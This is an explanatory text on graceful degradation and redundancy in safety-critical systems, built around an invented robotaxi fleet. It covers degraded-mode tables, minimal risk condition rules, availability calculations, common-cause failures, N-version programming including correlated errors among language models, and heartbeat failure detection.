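Engineers should specify reduced service as precisely as full service. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed a way to do this called the relaxation lattice. The designers list the constraints that the system tries to maintain, and write a specification for each set of constraints that might still hold. Dropping a constraint can only add to the permitted behaviours. In symbols, if *S* and *T* are sets of constraints,

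S ⊆ T implies behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S).

One of their examples is a priority queue with copies on several computers, and the taxi fleet's assistance desk could use such a queue. Requests for help wait in it, and operators take the most urgent first. Two constraints keep the copies consistent:

- an operator who takes a request can see every request that has arrived;
- an operator who takes a request can see which requests other operators have already taken.

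While both constraints hold, the desk has an ordinary priority queue. If the network splits and the first constraint fails, an operator may help a parked taxi while one in a junction waits unseen. If only the second fails, two operators may answer the same taxi. If both fail, both mistakes can happen. If the designers can protect only one constraint, it should be the first, because answering a taxi twice wastes only a few minutes of one operator's time.

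The difficulty is the number of specifications, since *n* constraints can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Shelton and Koopman consider it impractical to specify a response to every failure mode in a system with hundreds or thousands of parts. In their elevator, each program has a default behaviour and treats optional inputs as advice. When an input disappears, the program falls back on its default, even if no one planned for that combination of failures.

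They then measure how well the design degrades. A working part has a utility of 1 and a failed part has a utility of 0. The utility of the whole system depends on its parts and is zero if any critical function is lost. Their score counts the combinations of working parts that leave the system with some utility:

score = log₂(number of usable combinations) / number of parts.

A score of 0 means every part has to work, and a score of 1 means any combination will do. An elevator serving seven floors has 91 parts and scores 0.83. Without the programs that stand in for broken floor sensors, it has 84 parts and scores 0.77. In a simulator, the elevator delivered all its passengers in every usable combination tested, including one in which only the critical parts and the floor sensors worked.

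Because these scores are logarithmic, they can be high even when few combinations are usable. A score of 0.83 means that about one combination in 58,000 is usable, and 0.77 means about one in 524,000. The stand-in programs are therefore a much bigger improvement than the scores suggest. Optional parts also inflate the score. Adding 91 decorative lamps to the elevator, for example, would raise its score from 0.83 to 0.91. Shelton and Koopman warn against comparing very different systems, and the score is most useful for comparing two versions of one design.

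The score also rates an elevator that stops at every floor the same as one that works perfectly, because they had not yet worked out how much utility each usable combination provides. They also assume that every part is about equally likely to fail and that a failed part produces no output, so Pony.ai's false alarm would not fit their model.

When a component fails, designers can sometimes preserve its function by using another part of the system instead. *Improving system dependability with functional alternatives* (Shelton and Koopman, 2004) describes this as a complement to graceful degradation. For example, a car that has lost its steering motor might still steer slightly by braking the wheels on one side.

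### The minimal risk condition in current rules

For a driverless vehicle, the last degraded mode is the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, SAE's standard defining levels of driving automation. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. An earlier wording, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), did not require the vehicle to be stopped. A Level 3 system can rely on a human to take over when it reaches its limits. At Levels 4 and 5, as Stanford CIS (2022) explains, the driving system must bring the vehicle to this condition itself.

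The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" overstates what the definition requires, because a stop that only reduces the risk of a crash can qualify even if a safer place to stop was available. Smith reports in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard. He expects the term to change to "mitigated risk condition".

The UN's new rules for fully autonomous driving systems already use that term. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted them on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

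The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes explanatory text that describes the vehicle as fully stopped with its parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway, or in the nearest parking space. This guidance is not binding, and UNECE was still revising it in November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler warns that it is not authoritative. The same guide reports that China, the European Union, the United States and four other governments have asked to begin work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

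China's standard GB 44721-2026 goes further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, it requires a Level 4 vehicle to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A Level 3 vehicle must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Both must turn on their hazard lights. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later. The trade site Global China EV adds that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to do the driving.

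Local rules can also limit how long a stopped vehicle stays where it is. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that since October 30, 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles to send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) remains in force for the approval of fully automated vehicles. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, defines the minimal risk condition by its result, which is the greatest possible safety for passengers, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic.

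### Is stopping a safe default?

The case for stopping is strongest when the car can no longer sense or interpret its surroundings. BSI gives the example of a slow urban shuttle that might have to halt immediately if its forward lidar were damaged. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might instead move to the hard shoulder and stop gently. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco should have stayed where it was, because it had not detected that a pedestrian was underneath it. A stationary car cannot hit anyone, and a stop is also easier to verify than any other manoeuvre.

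The case against is that a stationary car can still cause harm, by delaying an ambulance or being hit by another vehicle. Smith objects to calling a system Level 4 if it would "simply pause in an active lane" in a way that a human driver would not. He says such a system arguably belongs in Level 3, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. He first wrote this some months before many Waymo cars paused at once in San Francisco, and quoted it again when that happened.

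The available standards make in-lane stops attractive to manufacturers. According to *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a catalogue entry from the Senegalese standards body ASN, ISO 23793-1 classifies the manoeuvres that bring a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. It contains requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. These are also the two most likely to leave a car blocking traffic.

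A straight stop on a bend can take a taxi out of its lane, which can be worse than blocking traffic. A taxi that braked from 15 metres per second on the 100-metre bend with its wheels straight would stop about four metres off its path, possibly in the oncoming lane.

Better evidence on where vehicles stop would help settle the dispute, but the UN rules may not produce it. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal, points out that the rules do not require a manufacturer to report a stop in an unsafe place, and do not define what an unsafe place is. A car that stops across a fire station's exit would count as having reached its mitigated risk condition.

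A car should stop in its lane only as a last resort. Designers who choose that response to a failure should have to name the lost ability that makes it unsafe to go any further. If the car can still see, steer and brake, they will seldom be able to name one. After a collision, however, the car should stay where it is until somebody has established that moving is safe.

### The taxi's degraded modes

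The table shows how this applies to the invented taxi. The taxi's normal top speed is 15 metres per second, and a small separate controller can brake and steer it along the last path the main computers planned.

| Part lost | Remaining ability | Permitted mode | Time limit | Condition for leaving the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger screen | All driving; voice announcements | Normal service | End of the shift | A technician replaces the screen |
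| Mobile link | All driving, but no help from the desk and no new trips | Finish the current trip, avoiding road works | 2 minutes without a link, then park in the next legal space | The link holds for 60 seconds without a break |
| One driving computer | All driving, but no spare | At most 8 m/s; take no new passengers; park | Second computer in control within 0.5 seconds; parked within 10 minutes | A technician replaces the computer and both pass a self-test |
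| Half the braking force | Steering; stops take twice the distance | At most 10 m/s; park | Below 10 m/s within 2 seconds; parked within 5 minutes | The brakes pass a test at the depot |
| Position on the map | Seeing and following the lane | At most 5 m/s, to a kerb clear of junctions | 30 seconds, then stop in the lane | Two independent position estimates agree for 10 seconds while the car is stationary |
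| Forward lidar | Cameras and radar, with poorer judgement of distance | At most 5 m/s, to the nearest kerb | Braking begins within 0.5 seconds; stopped within 20 seconds | A technician repairs and calibrates the lidar |
| Both driving computers | Braking and steering along the stored path | Stop in the lane with hazard lights on | Braking begins within 0.5 seconds; stopped about 4 seconds later | Staff arrive within 15 minutes and tow the car |
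| Knowledge of what is under or against the car after an impact | Movement, but with no assurance that it is safe | Stay still | At once | A person at the scene confirms that nobody is in contact with the car |

The half-second limits come from the bend, where the taxi leaves its lane after 0.73 seconds. The speed limit for weakened brakes comes from the stopping distance. A healthy taxi braking at 8 m/s² stops from 15 metres per second in 14 metres, and one with half the braking force stops from 10 metres per second in 12.5 metres. The ten-minute limit on running with one computer comes from the estimate of how often the second would fail too. The remaining numbers are judgements that a real team would have to justify.

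The row for a lost position covers the Pony.ai car's failure, in which a check wrongly reported a mismatch in the car's location. In this mode, a false alarm would only make the taxi drive slowly for a short distance to the kerb. If the position really were wrong, the car would still be following the lane its sensors detected. The designers don't need to know which has happened, provided that the response is acceptable in both cases.

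Parts can also fail together, and writing a row for every pair would make the table unmanageable. A workable rule is to apply the stricter of the two modes unless the engineers have written a row for that pair. One pair that needs its own row is a collision and the loss of the mobile link. A taxi in that state has no way to request an inspection underneath it, so it needs another way to get help, such as a telephone number on the door. For cases where more parts fail than the designers assumed, *Graceful degradation via versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) gives three specifications of behaviour that would still be meaningful in a distributed computer system.

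### How degraded modes go wrong

Air France Flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers changed from normal law to alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, shows how a degraded mode can work as designed and still leave people unable to cope.

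The two co-pilots at the controls had never trained for manual flight or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. When a mode is rarely used, people get little practice in it, its software seldom runs, and its faults can go unnoticed for years. *Graceful Degradation*, a guide from the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, recommends setting acceptance criteria for each mode and deliberately introducing faults to check that the mode meets them. A fleet operator can also use some modes routinely, for example by driving each taxi on its first computer one day and its second the next.

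When the control law changed, a message about the lost protections appeared on a screen and one of the pilots read part of it aloud, but the BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. An announcement should therefore tell people what they now have to do, as well as which mode the system has entered. For a taxi, the passenger needs to know that the car is about to park, the assistance desk needs to know why, and drivers behind need to see the hazard lights. The ISO (2024) standard on minimal risk manoeuvres covers such reports, both inside and outside the vehicle. Modes that work well are the most likely to go unannounced. If the second computer takes over so smoothly that nobody learns of it, the taxi may keep driving for weeks without a backup.

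Another common fault is switching back and forth between modes. Suppose a taxi's mobile link drops for three seconds in every thirty. If the taxi changed mode at each loss and each return, it would switch four times a minute, and any control that behaved slightly differently in the two modes would jerk each time. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means making a mode harder to leave than to enter. The taxi might enter the no-link mode after five seconds without contact and leave it only after 60 seconds of unbroken contact. A three-second gap would then not trigger the no-link mode, and after a gap long enough to trigger it, the taxi would stay in that mode until the link was steady.

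Flight 447's computers would return to normal law if the measured speed had recovered after ten seconds, and otherwise remain in alternate law for the rest of the flight. China's standard is stricter and requires someone to restart the vehicle's powertrain after an automatic stop before the driving system can operate again. Locking the mode prevents switching back and forth, but it can keep a healthy system in a reduced mode. An aircraft may then fly for hours without protections that would have worked, and a stopped taxi may have to wait in the road for a technician.

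ETSI also notes that leaving a mode when the original problem clears can expose a second problem, which the measure taken against the first may by then be holding back. For example, a taxi that slowed down because of a failed lidar might also have weak brakes. The software should lift the speed limit only when no remaining fault requires it, so it has to record every reason for the limit and not just the first.

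Entry conditions are hard to set when performance declines gradually. *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, AWS's guidance for software agents, warns that fixed alarm thresholds either go off too often during ordinary changes in traffic or miss a slow decline. For example, if a refund agent's database answers a little more slowly each day, the agent may never cross a response-time threshold, but half its queries could be timing out by the end of the month. The guidance recommends measuring each stage of an agent's work separately, from retrieving information to calling tools, and combining the signals.

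Repeated short failures need their own rule. ETSI advises replacing hardware or software that fails frequently, even if it recovers within the time limit each time. The taxi's rule could be to return to the depot after three entries into any degraded mode within an hour.

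## Choosing redundancy and calculating what it buys

When one of the taxi's driving computers fails, the other takes over within half a second. Redundancy means carrying more computers than the taxi needs, so that it can keep driving if one fails. Engineers can arrange the extra units in several ways, which differ in cost and in which failures they mask, or keep users from noticing.

### Five arrangements

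In a standby pair, one unit works and the other waits. A hot standby keeps an up-to-date copy of the active unit's data and can take over in seconds, while a cold standby has to start up first. A standby pair suits jobs that only one unit may do at a time, such as steering. Its particular danger is "split brain", in which both units become active at the same time and issue conflicting commands.

In an active-active pair, both units share the work. Nothing has to start up after a failure, and a failed unit is harder to overlook because both are in constant use. But ETSI's *Report on Models and Features for End-to-End Reliability* (2016) notes that if the units normally run at more than half their capacity, the surviving unit cannot carry the whole load after a failure, and some traffic is lost.

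With N+1 redundancy, several working units share one spare. This is much cheaper than doubling everything and suits programs that can run on any server, such as the fleet's dispatch software. It protects against one failure at a time.

A majority vote among three units can mask a wrong answer as well as a missing one. The voter passes on whatever two of them agree on, without first having to diagnose the faulty unit. With only two units, the system can detect a disagreement but can't settle it by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that compared a pair of different programs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the computers that moved the slats and flaps, and the crew could land without them. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.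 The argument for a third unit in a car is that a car in a junction has no equivalent safe state to fall back on.

Diverse designs do the same job in different ways, so a flaw in one may not be in the others. Separate teams can write the programs, or the buyer can choose existing products that compete with each other. In a related method called recovery blocks, the system checks one program's result and runs a different program if the check fails. ETSI doubts that diversity is worthwhile even for the most important network services, because products from different vendors may not work together and operating two kinds of hypervisor is hard.

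| Arrangement | Reason to choose it | Failures it masks | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pair | Only one unit may be in control | A unit that stops, after a short gap | Undetected wrong output; flaws in both units |
| Both units active | No start-up delay | A unit that stops, if the other can carry the load | Undetected wrong output; flaws in both units |
| N+1 spares | Low cost for many units | One stopped unit at a time | A second failure before the repair |
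| Three units with a vote | No time to diagnose a wrong answer | One wrong, late or missing answer | Two units wrong in the same way; a broken voter |
| Diverse designs | Design flaws matter more than broken hardware | A flaw in one design | Mistakes that several designers make; a wrong specification |

### Series and parallel

Parts are in series when a service needs all of them, and their availabilities multiply, as they did for the long-distance call. Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, their unavailabilities multiply:

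U = U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ.

Suppose the dispatch software runs on two servers, each with 99.9% availability, behind a single network link with 99.99% availability. The chance that both servers are down at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which amounts to about half a minute of downtime a year. The link adds about 53 minutes. A second link would remove nearly all of this downtime. A third server would be a waste of money because it could save at most half a minute a year.

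When a service needs *N* units and has *M* spares, it is available as long as no more than *M* units are down. If each unit has availability *a*, the availability of the group is

A = Σ C(N+M, i) × a^(N+M−i) × (1−a)^i, summed from i = 0 to M,

where C(N+M, i) is the number of ways to pick the *i* failed units. ETSI (2019) uses this formula to compare two designs with a target of 99.99%, both running on infrastructure with 99.999%. A fully duplicated pair of 99% units reaches only 99.989%. Two 99.9% units with one shared spare reach 99.9987%, although this is usually considered the weaker arrangement. The quality of the units mattered more than the type of redundancy.

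A single unit that fails every 10,000 hours on average and needs 3.25 hours to repair is down for about 171 minutes a year. A perfect pair is down for about 0.06 minutes, or just over three seconds. Three voting units are down for 0.17 minutes, three times as long as the pair, because a majority needs two working units and the pair needs only one. Voting protects against wrong answers, but a pair reduces downtime more and uses fewer units.

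The benefit of voting also depends on repair. If nobody replaces failed units, three voting units keep their majority for an average of 8,333 hours, less than the 10,000 hours a single unit lasts on its own. The three units are more reliable than one early on, so voting suits a short mission or a system that technicians inspect often.

### Coverage

A perfect pair detects every fault and switches over correctly. In practice, a program can hang while another part of the same unit keeps sending the "still working" signal, so the standby never takes over. Coverage, written *c*, is the probability that the system detects a fault and handles it correctly. The diagram adds coverage to a pair of identical units.

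```
                    2λc                       λ
  Both working  ------------>  One working  ------------>  Both failed
  (service up)  <------------  (service up) <------------  (service down)
       |              μ              ^            2μ
       |                             |
       | 2λ(1−c)                     | ν
       |                             |
       +------>   Missed fault  -----+
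                 (service down)
```

The labels are rates per hour. Each unit fails at rate λ, here 1/10,000, and a technician repairs it at rate μ, here 1/3.25. A covered fault moves the pair to the right, where one unit carries on. A missed fault takes the service down even though a healthy unit is available, until someone notices and switches over by hand, at rate ν. If that takes half an hour, ν is 2. The share of time for which the service is down is approximately

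2λ(1−c)/ν + (λ/μ)².

The two units together fail 1.75 times a year. With 95% coverage, the system misses one fault in 20, and each missed fault causes 30 minutes of downtime, so missed faults add about 2.6 minutes a year. That is nearly 50 times the downtime from both units failing at once.

A third unit can remove only the 0.06 minutes. It may even increase downtime, because if a missed fault in any of the three units stops the service, missed faults cause 3.9 minutes of downtime instead of 2.6. With two units, raising coverage from 95% to 99% cuts the 2.6 minutes to 0.5. Better detection remains the more effective choice until coverage reaches about 99.9%, where the two causes of downtime are equal.

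The 2.6-minute figure counts missed faults in both units, which fits a pair where both are active and either can stop the service. In a standby pair, only a missed fault in the active unit stops the service immediately, so the figure halves to 1.3 minutes. A missed fault in the standby unit has no effect until the active unit fails and there is no working unit to switch to. This is another reason to run the taxi on each of its computers in turn.

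Tola, Nencioni and colleagues found the same pattern in *Modeling and Evaluating NFV-Enabled Network Services under Different Availability Modes*, which simulated a network service made of three programs in series, each running on four units. They also allowed half an hour for a person to step in when an automatic switchover failed. With all four units needed, one hot backup and switchovers that worked 80% of the time, availability was 99.59%. Adding two more backups raised it to 99.61%, cutting downtime by less than two hours a year. Keeping the single backup but making switchovers work 99% of the time raised availability to 99.96%, cutting downtime by about 32 hours a year.

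Spare capacity inside the group helped even more. When each program could lose one of its four units and still carry its load, availability exceeded 99.998%, even with the 80% switchover, because losing one unit did not require a switchover that could fail.

These results depend on the assumed coverage. The IETF's *NFV Reliability using COTS Hardware*, a draft on running telephone functions on ordinary servers, notes that earlier reliability studies emphasised hardware failures, and it adds the "silent error", which the management system cannot detect. If a supplier states no coverage, its calculation in effect assumes 100%. A supplier who states a figure such as 95% should be able to show the fault-injection tests that support it.

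### A telephone switch with and without spares

The repair time in the example comes from a sales paper by Excel Switching Corporation, which also used Bellcore's method to estimate availability. The company assumed that a switch detects 95% of faults in active circuit boards and a smaller share in standby boards. It also assumed that each repair takes 3.25 hours, including the technician's journey, and that the software is updated once a year.

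| Main system | Spare line card | Channels | Downtime per year, in minutes | Mean time between failures, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not redundant | No | 96 | 22.82 | 43,453 |
| Not redundant | Yes | 96 | 14.23 | 110,796 |
| Redundant | No | 384 | 18.71 | 84,258 |
| Redundant | Yes | 384 | 0.93 | 98,513 |

Either kind of redundancy alone leaves most of the downtime, because the line cards and the rest of the switch are in series. Using both kinds cuts downtime by a factor of nearly 25. The redundant switches are also four times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy.

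The last column shows that most of the improvement comes from shorter outages. If these are failures that interrupt service, the switch without redundancy has an outage about every five years, lasting nearly two hours on average, while the fully redundant one has an outage about every 11 years, lasting ten minutes. ETSI likewise treats a standby as a way to shorten recovery, not to make failures rarer.

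These are a vendor's calculations about its own product, and the paper gives no record of outages in the field. One of its other figures shows how unrealistic such a model can be. Bellcore's hardware analysis estimated that a switch with two redundant rings would lose all its trunks for 0.000000001 minutes a year, or one minute in a billion years. That figure can only come from multiplying small probabilities as though nothing could affect both rings, when a fire in the building could disable both and is far more likely than the estimate allows.

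### Causes that units share

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It divides each unit's failures into two groups. A fraction β has a cause that takes out all the units together, such as a lost power supply, and the rest are independent. If a single unit has unavailability *U*, the unavailability of a pair is about

βU + (1−β)²U².

The first term usually dominates because it contains *U* rather than *U*². In the example, a β of 5% adds 5% of 171 minutes, or about 8.5 minutes, of downtime a year. The table combines this with the downtime from missed faults, using illustrative values of β.

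| Units | Coverage | β | Downtime per year, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | – | 171 |
| Two | 100% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Two | 95% | 0 | 2.7 |
| Two | 99% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two | 95% | 1% | 4.4 |
| Two | 95% | 5% | 11.1 |
| Two | 99% | 5% | 9.1 |

With a β of 5%, even excellent detection leaves nine minutes of downtime. A third identical unit would not help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The remaining option is to reduce β by separating the units. ETSI gives an example of poor separation, in which management software can place an active program and its standby on the same physical server, so that one hardware fault stops both.

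The effect on the taxi fleet is larger. Parking each affected taxi within ten minutes was supposed to limit the loss of both computers to one case in seven years, but that estimate assumed the computers fail independently. If just 1% of computer failures strike both computers in a taxi (β = 0.01), about 18 taxis a year lose both at once. The original estimate is roughly right only if β is below about one in 10,000. The designers should expect the fleet to need the emergency stop on the small separate controller several times a year.

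The model's β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare. A fleet may run for years before its operators can tell from the records whether β is 1% or 5%. The basic version also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, so it cannot represent one that disables two out of three.

### Programs written separately

Hardware units mostly fail from wear, and at different times. But identical programs contain identical bugs, so a standby that receives the same input as the failed unit may fail in the same way. N-version programming is meant to prevent this. Separate teams write *N* programs from one specification, and the system votes on their outputs.

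Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

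Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Students at different universities shared these faults, so a common teacher does not explain them.

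Algirdas Avižienis was a leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the problem was too small. In their own experiment with six programs, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Some of their own programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. They also argued that their critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to write different programs.

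The best evidence on the dispute comes from a NASA experiment, led by David Eckhardt, with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part, and the development method resembled the critics' own. The results, published in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also contradicted the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor changes to the way teams develop software would not greatly reduce shared failures.

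Voting still helps. In the original experiment, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, and a vote among three failed in about 40. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, predicts about one. Voting therefore reduced failures roughly 18-fold, rather than the predicted 600-fold or more. Knight and Leveson claimed no more than this, and only for the program they had tested. All these experiments used students and small programs, so the 18-fold reduction can't be used to predict what another project would get.

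Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. Joseph's distinction matters for railway signals, which can turn red if the vote gives no answer, but Knight and Leveson are right about a car on a bend, which still has to be steered.

Testing cannot show that redundant versions of the most critical software fail independently. Aviation authorities typically expect no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

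### Learned models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models write code cheaply. Extra versions are useful only if they fail differently, and recent work suggests that language models' errors often coincide.

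*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for more accurate models. Designers who replace two mediocre models with two good ones therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted. Mixing weak models with strong ones explains part of the poor result, but if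 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The 87% figure also weakens Joseph's defence of voting. A system that compares two answers and stops when they differ is safe only if wrong answers usually differ from each other, but here the wrong answers usually matched.

Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family, which conflicts with the 2025 result. The two studies used different tasks and model sizes, so both findings may be correct. Mistakes in the answer key can make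 models appear to share errors, but removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes such errors with an equation that plays the same role as the beta factor:

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξⱼ.

Here *U* is a random quantity common to all the models, which can be read as how misleading the question is, and ξⱼ is noise specific to model *j*. Both are standard normal. Model *j* errs when Zⱼ falls below a threshold, and ρ sets how much of the variation the models share.

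If three models each err 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when ρ is 0, 6.6% when ρ is 0.5, and 8.7% when ρ is 0.8. Adding more models lowers the error rate, but when ρ is 0.5 it never falls below 3.5%, however many models vote.

These studies all tested questions and estimates in text, so they do not show how often two driving models would overlook the same pedestrian. Models trained on the same recordings could plausibly miss the same things, and the designers should measure how often this happens before counting a second model as independent. For the shop's refund agent, a second language model is a weak check on whether a customer has already received a refund. A few lines of ordinary code that look up the order in the payment records are a better check, because the code cannot fail for the same reasons as the agent.

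### When the extra parts cost more than they save

ETSI warns that resilience mechanisms often make a system less resilient by making it more complicated. This can happen with a redundant pair, which needs a mechanism to detect failures and redirect the work. If the service cannot run without that mechanism, the mechanism is in series with the pair. In the example, redundancy reduces downtime from 171 minutes to 2.7. If the mechanism is available less than 99.968% of the time, it adds more downtime than the 168 minutes saved, and a single unit would have been better.

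The mechanism adds far less downtime if the service needs it only when something fails. Suppose it is available 99.95% of the time. It adds 263 minutes of downtime a year if every request passes through it, but less than two seconds if it is needed only for the pair's 1.75 switchovers, even if each failed switchover causes half an hour of downtime.

Complexity also creates risks that the formulas leave out. In *Dependability of the NFV Orchestrator*, Gonzalez, Nencioni and colleagues list central control and greater complexity among the new threats to the dependability of software-based networks. A pair needs twice as many repairs as a single unit, and during each repair a technician might unplug the wrong unit. More monitoring means more false alarms like the one that shut down the Pony.ai car.

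## Detecting failures and repairing them automatically

Suppose the planning program on a taxi's first computer hangs as the car enters a bend. The second computer still works, but it can keep the car in its lane only if it detects the hang, locks the first computer out of the steering and takes control, all within half a second. The first computer must then be repaired, or the taxi will have no backup.

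### The self-healing loop

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a general loop for this work. They were researchers at IBM, which was worried that large computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run. In their scheme a manager program monitors a component, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. In the taxi, the loop runs as follows:

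1. Monitor: the second computer stops receiving the first computer's regular messages.
2. Analyse: it asks the brake controller whether the first computer has gone silent there too, which rules out a broken cable between the two computers.
3. Plan: it looks up the response in the table of degraded modes.
4. Execute: it cuts the first computer off from the steering and takes over.

ETSI divides the restoration of service into two stages. Remediation limits the damage, and recovery returns the system to normal. In one of its examples, one of a server's two network cards fails. The traffic moves to the other card at once, which restores the service but leaves the server without a spare. The management software then moves the affected program to a server with two working cards. If the operator of a taxi fleet neglects recovery, more and more of its taxis will be running without a spare, and one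 more failure in any of those would force an emergency stop.

The two stages need different amounts of diagnosis. Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. Afterwards, a diagnostic program analyzes the logs to identify which module caused the trouble and sends a report to a developer. Reverting required detecting that the upgrade was bad, but not finding the cause. The taxi likewise has to switch computers before there is time to find out why the planner hung.

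### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that a unit sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), which compares failure detectors on recordings of real network traffic, distinguishes this "push" method from "pull" detectors, which send a question and wait for the reply. With either method, silence may mean that the unit has failed or that its message is late. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that heartbeat detectors eventually catch every failed unit but may temporarily suspect healthy ones.

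Suppose the taxi's active computer sends a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, and one message in 1,000 gets lost at random. If the second computer raises the alarm after *k* missed heartbeats in a row, it detects a real failure within about 20*k* milliseconds. The number of false alarms per taxi per hour is roughly

180,000 × (1/1,000)^k,

because there are 180,000 heartbeats in an hour. Suppose also that once in every 1,000 hours the active computer pauses for 150 milliseconds while it does some other work, and then carries on normally. The table gives the results for the fleet of 800 taxis running round the clock.

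| Missed heartbeats before the alarm | Detection time | False alarms from lost messages | False alarms from pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 3.5 million a day | 19 a day |
| 2 | 40 ms | 3,500 a day | 19 a day |
| 3 | 60 ms | 3.5 a day | 19 a day |
| 4 | 80 ms | 1.3 a year | 19 a day |
| 5 | 100 ms | one in 800 years | 19 a day |
| 10 | 200 ms | practically none | none |

Waiting for one more heartbeat cuts the false alarms from lost messages by a factor of 1,000, but it helps less with pauses, because one pause delays many heartbeats together. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the fleet would have 19 false alarms a day against about five real failures of an active computer, so four alarms in five would be false. The timeout has to exceed the longest ordinary pause, which here means using all of the 200 milliseconds that the designers allowed for detection on the bend. If the pauses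 lasted 300 milliseconds, no timeout within that limit would work, and the engineers would have to shorten the pauses.

"Accrual" detectors report a level of suspicion that rises as the silence goes on, instead of using a single threshold, and the application determines the response to each level. The taxi's second computer could prepare to take over after 100 milliseconds of silence, which does no harm if the alarm is false, and take control only after 200.

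### Watchdogs and checks on the output

A watchdog timer is a small, separate device that restarts a machine unless the program it guards regularly resets the timer. According to ETSI, the watchdog normally just restarts the machine because a more sophisticated response would require knowing the cause of the failure. ETSI also wants the watchdog isolated from the program so that one fault cannot disable both.

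Designers have to choose carefully which part of the program resets the watchdog timer. If a background task does it, the planner can hang without the watchdog detecting it. A better design resets the timer at the end of each planning cycle, and only if the new plan used a recent camera image. Heartbeats should likewise include the number of the latest image, not just a "still running" message.

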